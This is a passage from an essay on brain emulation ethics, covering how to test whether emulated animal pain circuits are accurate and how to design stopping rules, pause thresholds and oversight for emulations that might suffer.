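These results are good evidence for the model's fast taste and touch circuits, but very little evidence for anything like pain or fear. The bitter and Ir94e tests come closest, but they show only that an unpleasant taste can stop a feeding movement. None of the feeding and grooming tests involved injury or a state that outlasts its cause. Shiu and colleagues expect the model to do badly where neurons constantly inhibit one another at rest, and where slow chemical signals matter. For example, it missed the role of a neuron called Usnea,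 which seems to work through neuropeptides. Pain, fear and mood in animals depend heavily on both resting inhibition and slow chemical signals.

### The same equations in another fly

In *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026) ran the model's equations, with the same constant, on a map of a different fly's brain and nerve cord. They chose 15 pathways with a known role in behaviour and wrote down what would count as success before testing each one. They also repeated every test on a rewired network, in which each neuron had the same number of connections but different partners. Seven of the 15 pathways passed.

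The tuned response did not carry over well to the second fly. Its proboscis motor neuron did not fire when the sugar neurons fired at 100 spikes a second, the rate used to set the constant, and fired only about twice a second when the researchers doubled the input. Bitter taste still suppressed the response to sugar, although Minnick and colleagues had predicted it would not.

The escape pathway is an example of a missing reaction. When the researchers activated neurons that detect an approaching object, the giant fibre, which triggers a fly's emergency take-off, fired about 45 times a second. But the motor neuron it should have activated did not fire. In living flies, an electrical synapse helps join the two cells, and the map does not record electrical synapses. Someone watching only the motor neuron would have concluded that the threat had no effect. After the researchers added the connection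 by hand, the motor neuron fired when the giant fibre did, but adding the connection had built in that result.

Modellers can also build in learned avoidance. In *Specific, cumulative and reversible odour learning in a whole-brain connectome model*, Asis (2026) delivered punishment by driving 12 dopamine neurons directly, because the fly model has no pain sensors. Asis also wrote the rule by which dopamine weakens the synapses that make an odour attractive. After 30 pairings of an odour with punishment, the response to that odour in neurons that promote approach had fallen from 11.3 spikes a second to 0.3.

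This is weak evidence that anything felt bad to the model, because the rule and the injected signal were designed to produce avoidance. But Asis did not write into the rule how narrowly the learning would apply. The change was nearly eight times as large for the punished odour as for an unpunished one, and it almost vanished when the rule used the activity of randomly chosen neurons. This supports the accuracy of the odour wiring. Asis had also changed several of the original model's settings, and the new version fully reproduced only 8 of 13 results from Shiu and colleagues, with 3 partial matches and 2 failures. Each new version of a model therefore has to be tested for accuracy separately.

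### Older versions of the problem

In 1906 the French physicist and philosopher Pierre Duhem argued that an experiment never tests a hypothesis on its own. If a prediction fails, at least one of the assumptions behind it is wrong, but the failure does not show which. If an emulated mouse stays still on a hot plate, for example, the heat may not hurt it, its circuits may be faulty, or its simulated leg may not bend far enough. The developer can use Bayes' rule to estimate how likely each explanation is, but only if she had some idea of how likely each one was before the test.

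The sociologist Harry Collins described a closer parallel in his study of gravitational-wave research. Around 1970 the physicist Joseph Weber reported detecting gravitational waves with large aluminium bars. Other groups built similar detectors and found nothing. Physicists couldn't tell whether a detector worked without knowing whether there were waves to detect, and they needed a working detector to find that out. Collins called this the experimenters' regress.

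Weber's critics tried to escape the experimenter's regress by sending artificial pulses of known energy into the bar detectors, and found that his method of analysis detected them less well than theirs did. Collins pointed out that this calibration assumes that real gravitational waves resemble the artificial pulses. The philosopher Allan Franklin still thought it a perfectly reasonable test, and I think he was right about the bar detectors. The emulated mouse is a harder case, because the developer can calibrate nociception by sending it a heat signal of known strength but has no way to send it a known amount of distress.

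Psychologists face this problem when they measure something that has no outside standard, such as anxiety. In 1955, Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl proposed judging a test by a network of predictions. A good indicator of pain, for instance, should rise after an injury, fall with morphine and predict which places the animal later avoids. A faulty emulation is unlikely to match all of these predictions by luck, so matching them is much better evidence of accuracy than licking alone. However, an accurate emulation would match them all even if software could not feel.

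The history of the thermometer is more encouraging. Checking that mercury expands evenly as it warms seems to require a thermometer that already works. The philosopher Hasok Chang describes in *Inventing Temperature* (2004) how the physicist Henri Victor Regnault avoided this problem in the 1840s. Regnault required only that thermometers of the same type agree with one another. Mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass gave different readings at high temperatures, while air thermometers filled to different pressures agreed, so he preferred air.

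A developer could test an indicator of distress by asking two teams to build emulations from the same scan, each making its own guesses about what the scan leaves out. If the indicator gives the same reading in both emulations, it probably does not depend on those guesses, though it might still be measuring something other than distress. Early thermometer makers could check their instruments against what felt hot and cold. The nearest equivalent for an emulation is a person's report of pain, which a mouse cannot give.

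### Testing on harmless tasks

The kindest way to test an emulation's accuracy is to check how well it reproduces eating, sleeping and exploring, and to assume that its pain circuits are about as accurate. This works to the extent that the circuits overlap. In the original fly model, sugar activated 377 neurons and water activated 391, with 250 in common. Sugar and bitter shared only two. Accurate results for sugar are therefore some reason to trust the water circuit, but they provide little evidence about the particular neurons that process bitter taste.

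In the second fly, even the overlap between sugar and water was not enough for water alone to drive the proboscis motor neuron at all.

The wrong glutamate setting stopped bitter taste from suppressing feeding but left many of the model's other predictions unchanged. A harmless test would have given some warning, because false alarms in the proboscis screen rose from 1% to 16%. But the test would not have shown that the aversive circuits had stopped working.

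Success on harmless tasks supports the methods used throughout the emulation, such as tracing neurons and predicting their transmitters. But because of parameter degeneracy, an emulated mouse that behaves normally on a cool floor may still have the wrong settings for a hot one.

### Holding back the pain data

Engineers who train software often set aside part of their data, called a held-out set, and use it only for a final test. The developer could hold out everything known about how mice respond to harm. She would tune the emulation on harmless behaviour, write down how it should respond to heat, pinches and morphine, and then run the test once.

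More detailed predictions are better tests of accuracy. Suppose an accurate emulation has an 80% chance of reproducing the two separate bouts of licking that follow an irritant injection, and a faulty one has a 2% chance. A match would raise the chance that the emulation's circuits are accurate from 50% to 98%, compared with 71% for a single lick.

Evidence of this kind can prevent circular reasoning, because the developer can judge the circuits without relying on licking observed today. If other tests have already raised the probability of accurate circuits to 95%, licking in a new run raises the probability of distress from 50% to 89%, and an absence of licking lowers it to 13%.

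Held-out data are hard to protect. The builders already know that mice lick burned paws, and may unintentionally make choices that favour this behaviour in the emulation. If the emulation fails the test and they use the failure to find the fault, the data become tuning data and the builders need a new held-out set. Carboncopies' *The risk of "Science by Press Release" in the brain emulation community*, written in response to Eon Systems' announcement, calls for agreed success criteria and validation metrics. Eon says it is drafting a framework for describing an emulation's fidelity. Both the criteria and the framework would be more useful if they required builders to list the data they tuned on and the versions they discarded.

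Leaving the pain circuits untuned could also harm the emulated mouse. The circuits may be badly set throughout development, and the emulation may spend months in pain that the team has agreed not to look for. As a compromise, the team could tune on responses to pinches and hold back responses to heat for the final test. That test would be less independent, since the two kinds of pain share circuits, but the team could correct the worst errors early.

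The test result also applies only to the version tested, and most runs that might involve suffering happen in earlier versions of the emulation that could not pass.

### The mouse's own recordings

Researchers could record a living mouse's brain activity before preserving the brain, then check whether the emulation responds in the same way. Researchers in the MICrONS project have done the first step for about a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex. They recorded roughly 75,000 neurons while the mouse watched videos, then mapped the same tissue with electron microscopes.

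This distinguishes errors from individual differences, which comparison with other mice cannot do. If an emulation responds more strongly to heat than the average mouse, it may be faulty, or it may accurately copy a sensitive animal. Shiu and colleagues could reasonably test their predictions on other flies, but mouse brains vary more between individuals than fly brains do.

The recordings help only with the neurons and conditions they cover. For example, recording how this mouse's brain responds to a burn requires burning the mouse. The team cannot test the emulation with the same recordings it used to set the synapses, so it has to decide beforehand which ones to hold back. Recordings from human volunteers are the most useful, because the volunteers' ratings connect the recorded activity to a known experience, although only in the living brain.

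### Lesions and drugs

Another approach is to predict what happens when part of the brain stops working. A programmer can easily make a body controller produce paw licking, but faking the effects of silencing dozens of different neurons is much harder.

Shiu and colleagues used this method on the response to water. They tested six neurons that the model needed to extend the proboscis, and silencing five of them in living flies reduced the response. They also tested five that the model did not need, and silencing four of these in living flies made no difference. Minnick and colleagues disabled the mushroom body, the fly's memory centre, in their simulation. The simulated fly had reached 95% of 32 odour sources when intact, but reached only about 11% without the mushroom body. With a rewired network it reached 18%, so the result depended on the real wiring. This comparison matters because any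 random network might produce a walking fly if connected to a virtual body as Eon's was, as the neuroscientist Srinivas Turaga told The Transmitter.

A good held-out test for the emulated mouse would be to repeat the silencing experiment by Corder and colleagues, which should reduce licking but not the withdrawal reflex. Simulated morphine should have much the same effect. These tests can cause less pain than most, because each compares a heated run with one that should be less painful.

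The developer can check the emulation only against lesions and drugs whose effects researchers have measured in living mice. A match shows that an emulated circuit has the right causes and effects, but people disagree about whether that is enough for software to feel.

### The claim that suffering is now measurable

*The Mousing Problem* claims that brain emulation moves digital suffering "from philosophy to empirical measurement". It starts from Eon's fly and appeared on 8 March 2026, the same day as Andregg's announcement. It is the first version of a preprint on Zenodo, an open repository that does not peer-review papers.

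The preprint rests its case on three kinds of genetically altered mice, all more capable in some way than ordinary ones:

- **"Doogie" mice** have extra copies of a receptor component involved in learning. The review *NMDA Receptor Dependent Long-term Potentiation in Chronic Pain* says that they responded normally to brief pain but more strongly than other mice after inflammation.
- **PDE4B mice** have a less active form of an enzyme that breaks down a signalling molecule in neurons. The preprint cites McGirr, Lipina and colleagues (2015), in *Specific Inhibition of Phosphodiesterase-4B Results in Anxiolysis and Facilitates Memory Acquisition*. According to the review *Phosphodiesterase 4B*, these mice showed less fear, explored more and did better on tests that involved nothing unpleasant.
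- **ARHGAP11B mice** carry a gene otherwise found only in humans. They grew a larger neocortex and had increased cognitive abilities, as *Human‐specific ARHGAP11B ensures human‐like basal progenitor levels in hominid cerebral organoids* reports.

The preprint concludes from these three examples that how a brain becomes more intelligent, rather than intelligence itself, determines how it feels and suffers. Three examples are too few to establish a general rule, but the first two mice support the smaller claim that changes which improve learning can have quite different effects on pain and fear.

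They also do not show that anyone can measure suffering in an emulation. Researchers could infer the mice's pain and fear from behaviour because the mice were living animals. To make the same inference about an emulation, they would have to know that its affective circuits were accurate, and the circle puts that accuracy in doubt. Researchers can measure every simulated voltage in an emulation, but inferring feelings from those voltages is as uncertain as before. Andregg himself writes that nobody knows what Eon's fly experiences.

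The preprint also coins the term "Mousing" for creating something that can suffer, purely as a tool, without taking responsibility for the life it will have. It is reasonable to object to this whether or not suffering can be measured. The preprint's claim that no existing ethical framework covers the problem is too strong, since AMP and Sandberg's principle of assuming the most both do.

The altered mice could be more useful as held-out tests. If a developer has not tuned an emulation on the Doogie results, she can make the same change to its simulated receptors and check whether its responses to brief pain stay normal while its responses after inflammation increase. The emulation would need detailed receptors and synapses that change with use, and a successful test would cause it pain. The ARHGAP11B change is unsuitable because the gene acts while the brain is growing, and an emulation of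 an adult mouse begins with its wiring complete. Reducing PDE4B activity would be the kindest of the three changes to test, because it should make an accurate emulation less afraid.

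## Rules for stopping an experiment

After all the tests described so far, a developer will still not be certain whether her emulated mouse is in distress, but she has to decide whether to let it run. If she waits until the mouse thrashes, she will decide in a hurry, while she still wants the result. A stopping rule, which she writes before the run, defines what evidence will pause or end it. Laboratories that use living animals have used such rules for decades.

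### Humane endpoints

A humane endpoint is a sign, chosen before an animal experiment begins, at which researchers end or change the experiment to limit suffering. For example, a protocol may require staff to kill any mouse that loses 20% of its body weight.

In 1985 David Morton and P. H. M. Griffiths proposed scoring several aspects of an animal's condition separately, so that staff would not rely on a general impression. One widely used sheet based on their scheme has five lines:

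| | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appearance | Normal | Poorly groomed | Rough coat, runny eyes or nose | Hair on end, hunched |
| Eating and weight | Normal | Down less than 5% | Down 10–15% | Not eating or drinking |
| Temperature, pulse, breathing | Normal | Slight changes | Off by 1–2°C, or rates up 30% | Off by more than 2°C, or rates up 50% |
| Undisturbed behaviour | Normal | Minor changes | Less active, keeps apart | Squeals, bites itself, or lies very still |
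| Response to handling | Normal | Slightly dull or jumpy | Clearly abnormal | Violent, or almost none |

If an animal scores 3 on more than one line, the scorer adds an extra point for each 3, so the maximum is 20. A total of 0–4 counts as normal. At 5–9, staff watch the animal closely and consider painkillers. At 10–14, they must relieve its suffering and consider ending the experiment. A total of 15 or more indicates severe pain.

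Suppose that on the day after surgery a mouse has a rough coat (2), has lost 12% of its weight (2), breathes slightly fast (1), keeps away from its cage-mates (2) and is jumpy when handled (1). Its total is 8, so staff give it a painkiller and check it more often. By the next morning it is hunched (3), has stopped eating (3) and scores 2 on each of the other three lines. Those scores add up to 12, and an extra point for each 3 brings the total to 14. Staff must then give it more relief and decide whether to kill it.

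OECD guidance issued in 2000 defines a humane endpoint as the earliest indicator of severe pain, severe distress, suffering or impending death. EU Directive 2010/63 requires researchers to class each procedure as mild, moderate, severe or non-recovery (the animal never wakes from the anaesthetic). The directive lists inescapable shock that produces learned helplessness as an example of a severe procedure. It protects living vertebrates and cephalopods, so it does not cover emulated animals.

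Laboratories apply endpoints unevenly. Nuno Franco and colleagues reviewed studies of tuberculosis in mice published between 1997 and 2009 and found progress in the use of humane endpoints, but no significant change in the share of studies in the most severe category. Researchers may also base endpoints on signs that appear late. In a mouse model of Huntington's disease, Kate Littin and colleagues reported in 2008 that behaviour changed before the clinical signs appeared. If staff check a cage once a day, a mouse that deteriorates in the evening may suffer all night.

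A developer can copy the structure of the score sheet, with several indicators, a graded response and actions that the team agrees on before the first run. The indicators must be different for an emulated brain without a body, because it has no coat or weight to check and would always score as normal on the original sheet.

### The revived pig brains

The nearest precedent for a brain without a body is a Yale experiment on the brains of pigs slaughtered for food. *Restoration of brain circulation and cellular functions hours post-mortem* (Vrselja, Daniele and colleagues, 2019) describes how the team pumped an oxygen-carrying fluid through the brains' blood vessels for six hours, starting four hours after death. The blood vessels responded to drugs again, and many cells that would have decayed stayed intact.

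The team had three protections against creating a conscious brain. The fluid contained drugs that block neural activity. *Precautionary Principle and Post-Mortem Brain Resuscitation* reports that the researchers also monitored the brain's global electrical activity throughout. No organised activity appeared, but Medical Xpress (2019) reports that they had anaesthetics and cooling ready in case it did, and had agreed beforehand that experiments involving such activity could not go ahead without clear ethical standards and institutional oversight.

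The Yale rule has an early trigger, since organised activity across the whole brain would appear well before anyone could show that the brain was in pain. Researchers could also apply the rule without agreeing on whether a revived pig brain could feel. However, organised activity never appeared, so nobody knows whether the anaesthetic would have worked in time. Its absence is also hard to interpret, because a brain might have regained organised activity without the blocking drugs.

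Five years later, *Liver protects neuron viability and electrocortical activity in post-cardiac arrest brain injury* described a similar system that another team used for isolated brains, some of them connected to a liver. This team wanted electrical activity in the cortex to return and measured it as a sign of recovery. The same activity can therefore be a reason to stop one experiment and the goal of another with a different purpose.

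Emulation projects have that problem from the start, because their builders are trying to produce organised activity across the whole brain. They can use the Yale rule only at the beginning, while they test separate circuits and don't need the brain to work as a whole. After that they need a trigger that distinguishes distress from ordinary activity.

### Organoids and mice with human cortex

Brain organoids are small clusters of neurons grown from human stem cells. In 2021 a committee of the US National Academies concluded that organoids were extremely unlikely to feel pain or be conscious in the foreseeable future, according to Relias Media's *IRBs Facing Ethically Controversial Questions on Brain Research*. The committee was told to make no recommendations, and existing review boards kept responsibility for the work.

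Researchers have since joined organoids into larger structures, including a four-part model of the human pain pathway. In Stanford Law School's *As Brain Organoid Science Grows More Complex, So Do the Questions*, the Stanford bioethicist Hank Greely estimates that 20 connected organoids could be about the size of a mouse brain, and says that mice almost certainly feel pain. He told Prabhune (2025), in *As Neural Organoid Research Accelerates, Scientists Discuss Ethics*, that the United States has separate kinds of boards for research on people and on animals, but organoids are neither. An emulated mouse would also fall outside both categories.

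In September 2026 Sergiu Pașca's laboratory at Stanford reported a harder case, in which researchers bred mice without most of the cortex and hippocampus, leaving them with about half the usual brain tissue. Soon after the mice were born, the researchers placed four human organoids in the empty space. The tissue grew and connected to the animals' nervous systems. WYSO's *Mice with human brain cells offer a tool to study disease* (2026) reports that mice with the human tissue did better on memory tasks than mice whose gap was left empty. Hongkui Zeng of the Allen Institute, who was not involved, told WYSO that using the technique in larger, longer-lived animals would raise concerns.

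*When sentience becomes a moving target* (Lavazza, 2026) argues that these mice's capacity to suffer may change as the human tissue matures. The mice might suffer more, lose the usual ways of showing it, or have unfamiliar experiences. The results so far are hard to interpret. Mice with human tissue, mice with the gap and ordinary mice pulled away from heat and touch in much the same way, but withdrawal is weak evidence of how unpleasant the pain is. The mice with human tissue spent less time in the centre of a dark chamber and reared up less often, which researchers usually treat as possible signs of anxiety.

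The legal scholar Nita Farahany and Seth propose welfare checks at intervals set in advance. Oversight committees could change, pause or stop the study if the familiar signs became less reliable. Lavazza supports this and wants more cautious stopping criteria as the tissue matures. Farahany and Seth's proposal suits emulations well, because each round of tuning can change both what an emulation feels and how it shows it.

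Nobody has yet written such rules into general guidance. In November 2025, 70 scientists, ethicists, patient advocates and others met at Asilomar in California to discuss organoids. *From Principles to Practice* (Montojo, 2026) says that the field still has to turn the meeting's principles into clear guidance on animal welfare and on when a study needs specialised review.

### A threshold for pausing

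When a living mouse reaches an experiment's humane endpoint, staff often have to kill it. A developer can pause an emulation and resume it an hour later, so she can stop on much weaker evidence of distress. How much evidence she needs depends on how bad it would be to pause an emulation that isn't in distress, compared with continuing to run one that is.

Let p be the chance that the emulation is in distress. Let M be the harm of letting a distressed emulation run until the next check, and F the cost of pausing one that was fine. Pausing is the better choice if

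p × M > (1 − p) × F

which is the same as

p > F / (F + M)

If the laboratory judges a missed case to be 19 times as bad as a needless pause, it should pause whenever the chance of distress is above 1 in 20, or 5%. The figure of 19 is an ethical judgement that no experiment can provide. The same calculation gives different thresholds for different actions. Abandoning the whole project requires a much higher chance of distress, because doing so needlessly is far worse than pausing needlessly.

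The suffering an experiment could cause grows with the number of copies and the length of the run. Bradley and Saad argue that even a 1% chance that an emulation has moral interests like a person's requires a justification, because developers may run many copies for a long time. If 1,000 copies each run for 100 hours, a 1% chance that they all suffer throughout amounts to 1,000 expected hours of suffering.

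The developer finds p by estimating how likely distress would be if software can feel, then multiplying that by 40%, the laboratory's estimate of the chance that software can feel. For the nearly finished mouse on a cool floor, she starts with an invented figure of 2%. This gives an overall chance of 0.8%, which is below the threshold, so she may begin the run. For the badly tuned mouse of the second stage, she starts with 30%. The overall chance is then 12%, which is above the threshold before the run begins.

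Access Monitor Prevent, taken strictly, would rule out the second mouse. The threshold would still let her run it if she reduces the harm a mistake would do. Suppose she reduces M from 19 times F to 5 times F by using one copy, keeping the run short and silencing the neurons that seem to make pain unpleasant. The threshold then rises to 1 in 6, or about 17%, and the run becomes acceptable. If she cannot reduce M, she needs a benefit large enough to persuade an ethics committee, as she would with a living mouse.

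### Adding up the readings

Once the run begins, the developer needs a way to combine one reading with the next. During the Second World War the statistician Abraham Wald devised a test for inspecting military supplies that ends as soon as the evidence is strong enough. The inspector multiplies the likelihood ratios of successive observations and compares the running total with two boundaries:

pause if the total reaches (1 − β) / α

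end the test with a finding of no distress if the total falls to β / (1 − α)

Here α is the acceptable chance of a false alarm and β is the acceptable chance of missing distress. If the developer accepts a 10% chance of a false alarm but only a 1% chance of a miss, the boundaries are 9.9 and about 1/90.

Suppose a monitor takes one reading per simulated minute from an indicator with 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity. Each alarm multiplies the running likelihood ratio for distress by 4, and each clear reading divides it by 4.

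| Minute | Reading | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Clear | 1/4 |
| 2 | Alarm | 1 |
| 3 | Alarm | 4 |
| 4 | Clear | 1 |
| 5 | Alarm | 4 |
| 6 | Alarm | 16, so pause |

The run pauses once alarms outnumber clear readings by two. Ending the test with a finding of no distress takes four more clear readings than alarms, a higher threshold meant to keep misses rarer than false alarms. If the readings are independent, the test gives a false alarm for about 6% of comfortable mice and misses about 0.4% of distressed ones.

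This agrees with the threshold for the nearly finished mouse. A total of 16 is enough for a pause because it raises the mouse's overall chance of distress from 0.8% to 10%. A total of 4 raises it only to 3%, which is too low.

Wald's test assumes that the mouse is either distressed throughout or comfortable throughout. If a mouse became distressed after an hour of clear readings, the total would be so low that it would take many alarms to pause the run. In 1954 the statistician E. S. Page published a method that avoids this problem. In its simplest form, a score starts at 0, rises by 1 with each alarm, falls by 1 with each clear reading and never drops below 0. The run pauses when the score reaches a chosen level.

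| Score that pauses the run | Average time between false alarms | Average time to catch distress |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30 minutes | 3 minutes |
| 3 | 2.3 hours | 4 minutes |
| 5 | 38 hours | 8 minutes |
| 10 | 4.4 years | 16 minutes |

All these times come from simulations that assume independent readings. Suppose the mouse becomes distressed once in every 10,000 minutes. With a pausing score of 2, the developer gets about 333 false alarms in that time and the mouse suffers for about 3 minutes. With a score of 5, she gets four or five false alarms and the mouse suffers for about 8 minutes.

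If an engineer has to review each pause, 333 interruptions will delay research that might spare living mice, and the engineer may start dismissing alarms without reading them. Avoiding that could justify five extra minutes of possible distress. If software can check the paused emulation in a few seconds, false alarms cause almost no disruption and the extra five minutes are hard to justify. The laboratory could also use both levels, with an automatic check at 2 and a call to an engineer at 5.

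### Correlated errors and unknown states

These error rates assume that each reading is independent evidence, but readings from one emulation all come from the same wiring. In the worst case, a fault makes every reading in a run repeat the first. Four clear readings then provide only as much evidence as one, but the total still falls to 1/256, and Wald's test ends with a finding of no distress. The test then misses 20% of distressed mice instead of 0.4%, and false alarms rise from 6% to 20%.

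Adding indicators helps only if they fail for different reasons. A grimace, a lick and a squeak may all depend on one faulty connection in the brainstem. The developer can measure how often the indicators fail together in living mice with known faults, and count those that usually fail together as one. She can also pause the experiment when any one indicator appears, but conclude that there is no distress only when several indicators that rely on different circuits are absent.

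Unfamiliar states cause a different failure. When the emulation leaves the calibration range and the monitor displays "unknown", the likelihood ratio is 1, so the total does not change. The mouse could remain in such a state for a simulated year without the total reaching either boundary.

The developer can prevent this with a limit on expected distress. Suppose she allows six expected minutes of distress per run before someone has to review it. For the badly tuned mouse, at a 12% chance of distress, the allowance runs out after 50 simulated minutes (0.12 × 50 = 6). For the nearly finished mouse, at 0.8%, it lasts for 12.5 simulated hours. The limit works even if every reading is "unknown", because she can calculate it from the starting estimate alone. Since the limit depends on that estimate, someone outside the team should approve it before the run.

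### When the emulation runs faster than its makers

When an emulation runs at a tenth of real speed, its developers have plenty of time to respond to an alarm. If an engineer takes ten minutes, an emulated mouse lives through one minute. At 1,000 times real speed, the mouse lives through 10,000 minutes, or about seven days. If an alarm goes off at that speed on Friday evening and nobody returns for 60 hours, the mouse would be in distress for nearly seven years.

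During one stage of her training, Emma, Bradley and Saad's fictional emulation, experiences about 10 million subjective years in just under two calendar years. At that rate, about a century of subjective time passes during a ten-minute response, whether in one copy or spread over many.

Pauses in a fast emulation have to be automatic. The safest way is to build the monitor into the simulation loop, so that the emulation cannot begin its next simulated minute until the monitor has processed the last one. If the monitor crashes, the emulation stops too. This slows every run a little, and developers in a hurry will want to let the emulation run ahead of its monitor, but at 1,000 times real speed, almost 17 simulated minutes pass for each second the monitor lags.

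Running an emulation faster also makes false alarms more frequent. With a pausing score of 2, the mouse would trigger one every 1.8 seconds of real time, too often for anyone to review. A score of 10 would reduce this to one about every day and a half, and still catch distress after an average of 16 simulated minutes, or about one second of real time. A laboratory can thus have both few interruptions and short episodes of distress if its indicators are good and independent, but not if they share a fault, which may last for years of emulated time before it gives a different reading.

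### What to do with a distressed emulation

Pausing should come first, because it is immediate and reversible. A paused emulation does no processing, so on almost any view it feels nothing. But the saved state preserves the distress, which will resume when the run does. A permanent pause is also hard to distinguish from deletion. Even a temporary one can harm a human emulation if it is long, since he may wake to find that years have passed and people he knew have died.

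While the emulation is paused, the developer can examine the saved voltages for as long as she likes without causing more distress. She should avoid running extra copies to investigate, because each copy may experience the same distress.

If the plate caused the pain, she can cut the heat signal and resume. That won't relieve pain that arises inside the brain. Cutting all input, including touch and the sense of where the limbs are, could increase the distress. If Pandit is right about paralysed patients, a brain may become distressed when its commands to move get no response.

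If an emulated mouse is burned, rolling back to an earlier snapshot returns its brain to its state before the burn. The burn still happened, and the rollback erases the memory that might have led someone to discover it. Rollback is useful only if the developer changes whatever went wrong and the emulation was not already in distress when the snapshot was taken. An emulated person would also lose everything they had thought and learned since the snapshot, and might reasonably refuse.

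A simulated anaesthetic or painkiller, similar to the Yale team's plan, is suitable when the run has to continue, for instance to let a seizure end. The emulation needs working receptors for the drug. A drug that acts mainly on the output circuits would quieten the mouse but leave it in pain, so the developer needs some evidence that the drug works in this emulation before relying on it.

Deleting an emulation is certain to end its distress. Killing is the standard response to severe suffering in living mice, and most people who accept that would also accept deleting an emulated mouse. Deleting a human emulation may be a serious wrong. Bradley and Saad count the routine deletion of copies of Emma, a human emulation, as the destruction of many persons, including early copies that threatened nobody. They allow that a life of constant mistreatment might be worse than destruction, but a company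 that caused the mistreatment can hardly use this as a general excuse for deletion.

Keeping backups avoids some of this. Bradley and Saad object that backups create more emulations to look after, and that nobody has a good criterion for when to make one or a plan to prevent their eventual destruction. Someone could also steal a stored copy and run it with no stopping rule. If nobody can relieve an emulated mouse's distress, deleting the emulation after a short review seems better than storing it indefinitely. Deleting an emulation of a person should be a last resort, and the person's wishes while alive should count.

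### Who holds the switch

A stopping rule gives the team a reason to want fewer alarms. If every alarm halts work for an afternoon, the quickest remedy may be to tune the emulation until the indicators no longer set off alarms. The team would then be acting on the incentive Bradley and Saad describe, to prevent the appearance of suffering, and the indicators would become as uninformative as paw-licking that has been tuned.

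The laboratory can reduce the temptation by putting people who do not build the emulation in charge of the rule. They could keep some indicators secret from the builders and store the alarm log where the builders cannot edit it. Bradley and Saad think a welfare officer inside the company may be necessary to represent an emulation's interests, but is far from sufficient.

A company may also say that if it slows down, a less careful rival will succeed first. Bradley and Saad reply that this fear creates a race, because every company that acts on it gives the others the same reason not to slow down.

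Chomanski (2022), in *Sims and Vulnerability*, looks for institutions that would work even if scientists, regulators and inspectors are mostly self-interested. He considers licences for creating emulations, but expects interest groups to capture the body that grants them. He also doubts that research review boards would work, since there is little solid evidence that they protect the people and animals they already cover. The US Animal Welfare Act is a poor model too, because it excludes the rats and mice that laboratories use most.

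Chomanski suggests competing protection agencies for human emulations. An emulation that earned money could pay an agency to guard its interests, and switch to another if the agency did badly. This might suit a finished emulation with a job, but it doesn't help one that is too confused to sign a contract, and the risk of undetected distress is greatest in that state.

Chomanski's proposal for animal emulations is more promising. He would let other people sue on behalf of an abused emulation and keep part of the damages. Laboratories would then face the threat of lawsuits from outsiders, who would have a financial reason to look for abuse. Chomanski notes that plaintiffs might want abuse to happen because they would profit from it, and suggests that liability insurers could help to limit this.

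A court would struggle to decide whether an emulated mouse had been in distress, but it could decide much more easily whether the laboratory had ignored an alarm, switched off the monitor or exceeded its limit on expected distress. If the law made those acts the offence, the court would not have to decide whether the mouse had been in distress. An insurer could also check the laboratory's records for those acts before selling it a policy.

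### Precaution or a ban

The philosopher Jonathan Birch, who led the review behind the eight criteria for animal pain, has since proposed a broader precautionary framework. He calls a system a sentience candidate if the evidence implies a realistic possibility of feeling that would be irresponsible to ignore. The evidence must also be rich enough for people to identify risks to the system's welfare and to design and assess precautions. Birch wants precautions for sentience candidates to be proportionate to the risk and chosen through public deliberation, not by experts alone. He calls a system an investigation priority if it doesn't meet both conditions but urgently needs study.

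The nearly finished mouse emulation would probably be a sentience candidate, because people can infer what might hurt it from its resemblance to a living mouse. The badly tuned one may be just as able to suffer, but if most of its states are "unknown", nobody can say which precautions would help. Under Birch's definitions it might count only as an investigation priority, although it could need protection more. The limit on expected distress is one precaution that people can apply without knowing what the distress would be like.

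Some critics fear that concern for beings that may not have minds will demand too much sacrifice from people. *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI* (Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong, 2025), a review of Birch's book and two others, refers to this worry in its title. For an emulation, the size of the sacrifice depends on the precaution. An automatic pause uses a little computing time, while a ban could delay treatments for years.

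The philosopher Thomas Metzinger does propose a ban. He wants a global moratorium, initially until 2050, on research that aims at artificial consciousness or knowingly risks creating it. His fear is an explosion of suffering in machines that could eventually outnumber every animal that has ever lived. In his account, suffering has four requirements:

- The system is conscious.
- It has a conscious model of itself.
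- Some of its states feel bad.
- It experiences those states as simply real and its own, and cannot step back from them.

Metzinger thinks a system could not suffer if engineers could reliably prevent any one of these four conditions, and he wants research into how to do so. This approach mostly wouldn't work for brain emulation, because a good copy of a human brain would include all four. It might work for an emulation with a narrow purpose, such as testing how a drug affects vision.

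Critics object that Metzinger does not list which experiments the ban would cover, and that a company that expected to profit would lobby against it or move abroad. Chomanski adds that a ban would give up whatever good emulations might do and could push the work into black markets. Another objection is that emulations might have pleasant lives, which a ban would prevent. This objection is weak for unfinished emulations, since the likely errors seem to cause more suffering than pleasure. Enforcement problems are more serious, but they also apply to stopping rules.

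The ban's vagueness is easier to fix. Governments could leave most emulation research alone and prohibit the few practices in which an undetected fault would do the most harm, such as running an emulated mammal faster than its monitor can follow, subjecting one to inescapable shocks, or making thousands of copies of an untested version. A laboratory could apply for an exemption by showing that its automatic pause works, starting with tests on simulated faults in an emulation too simple to suffer.
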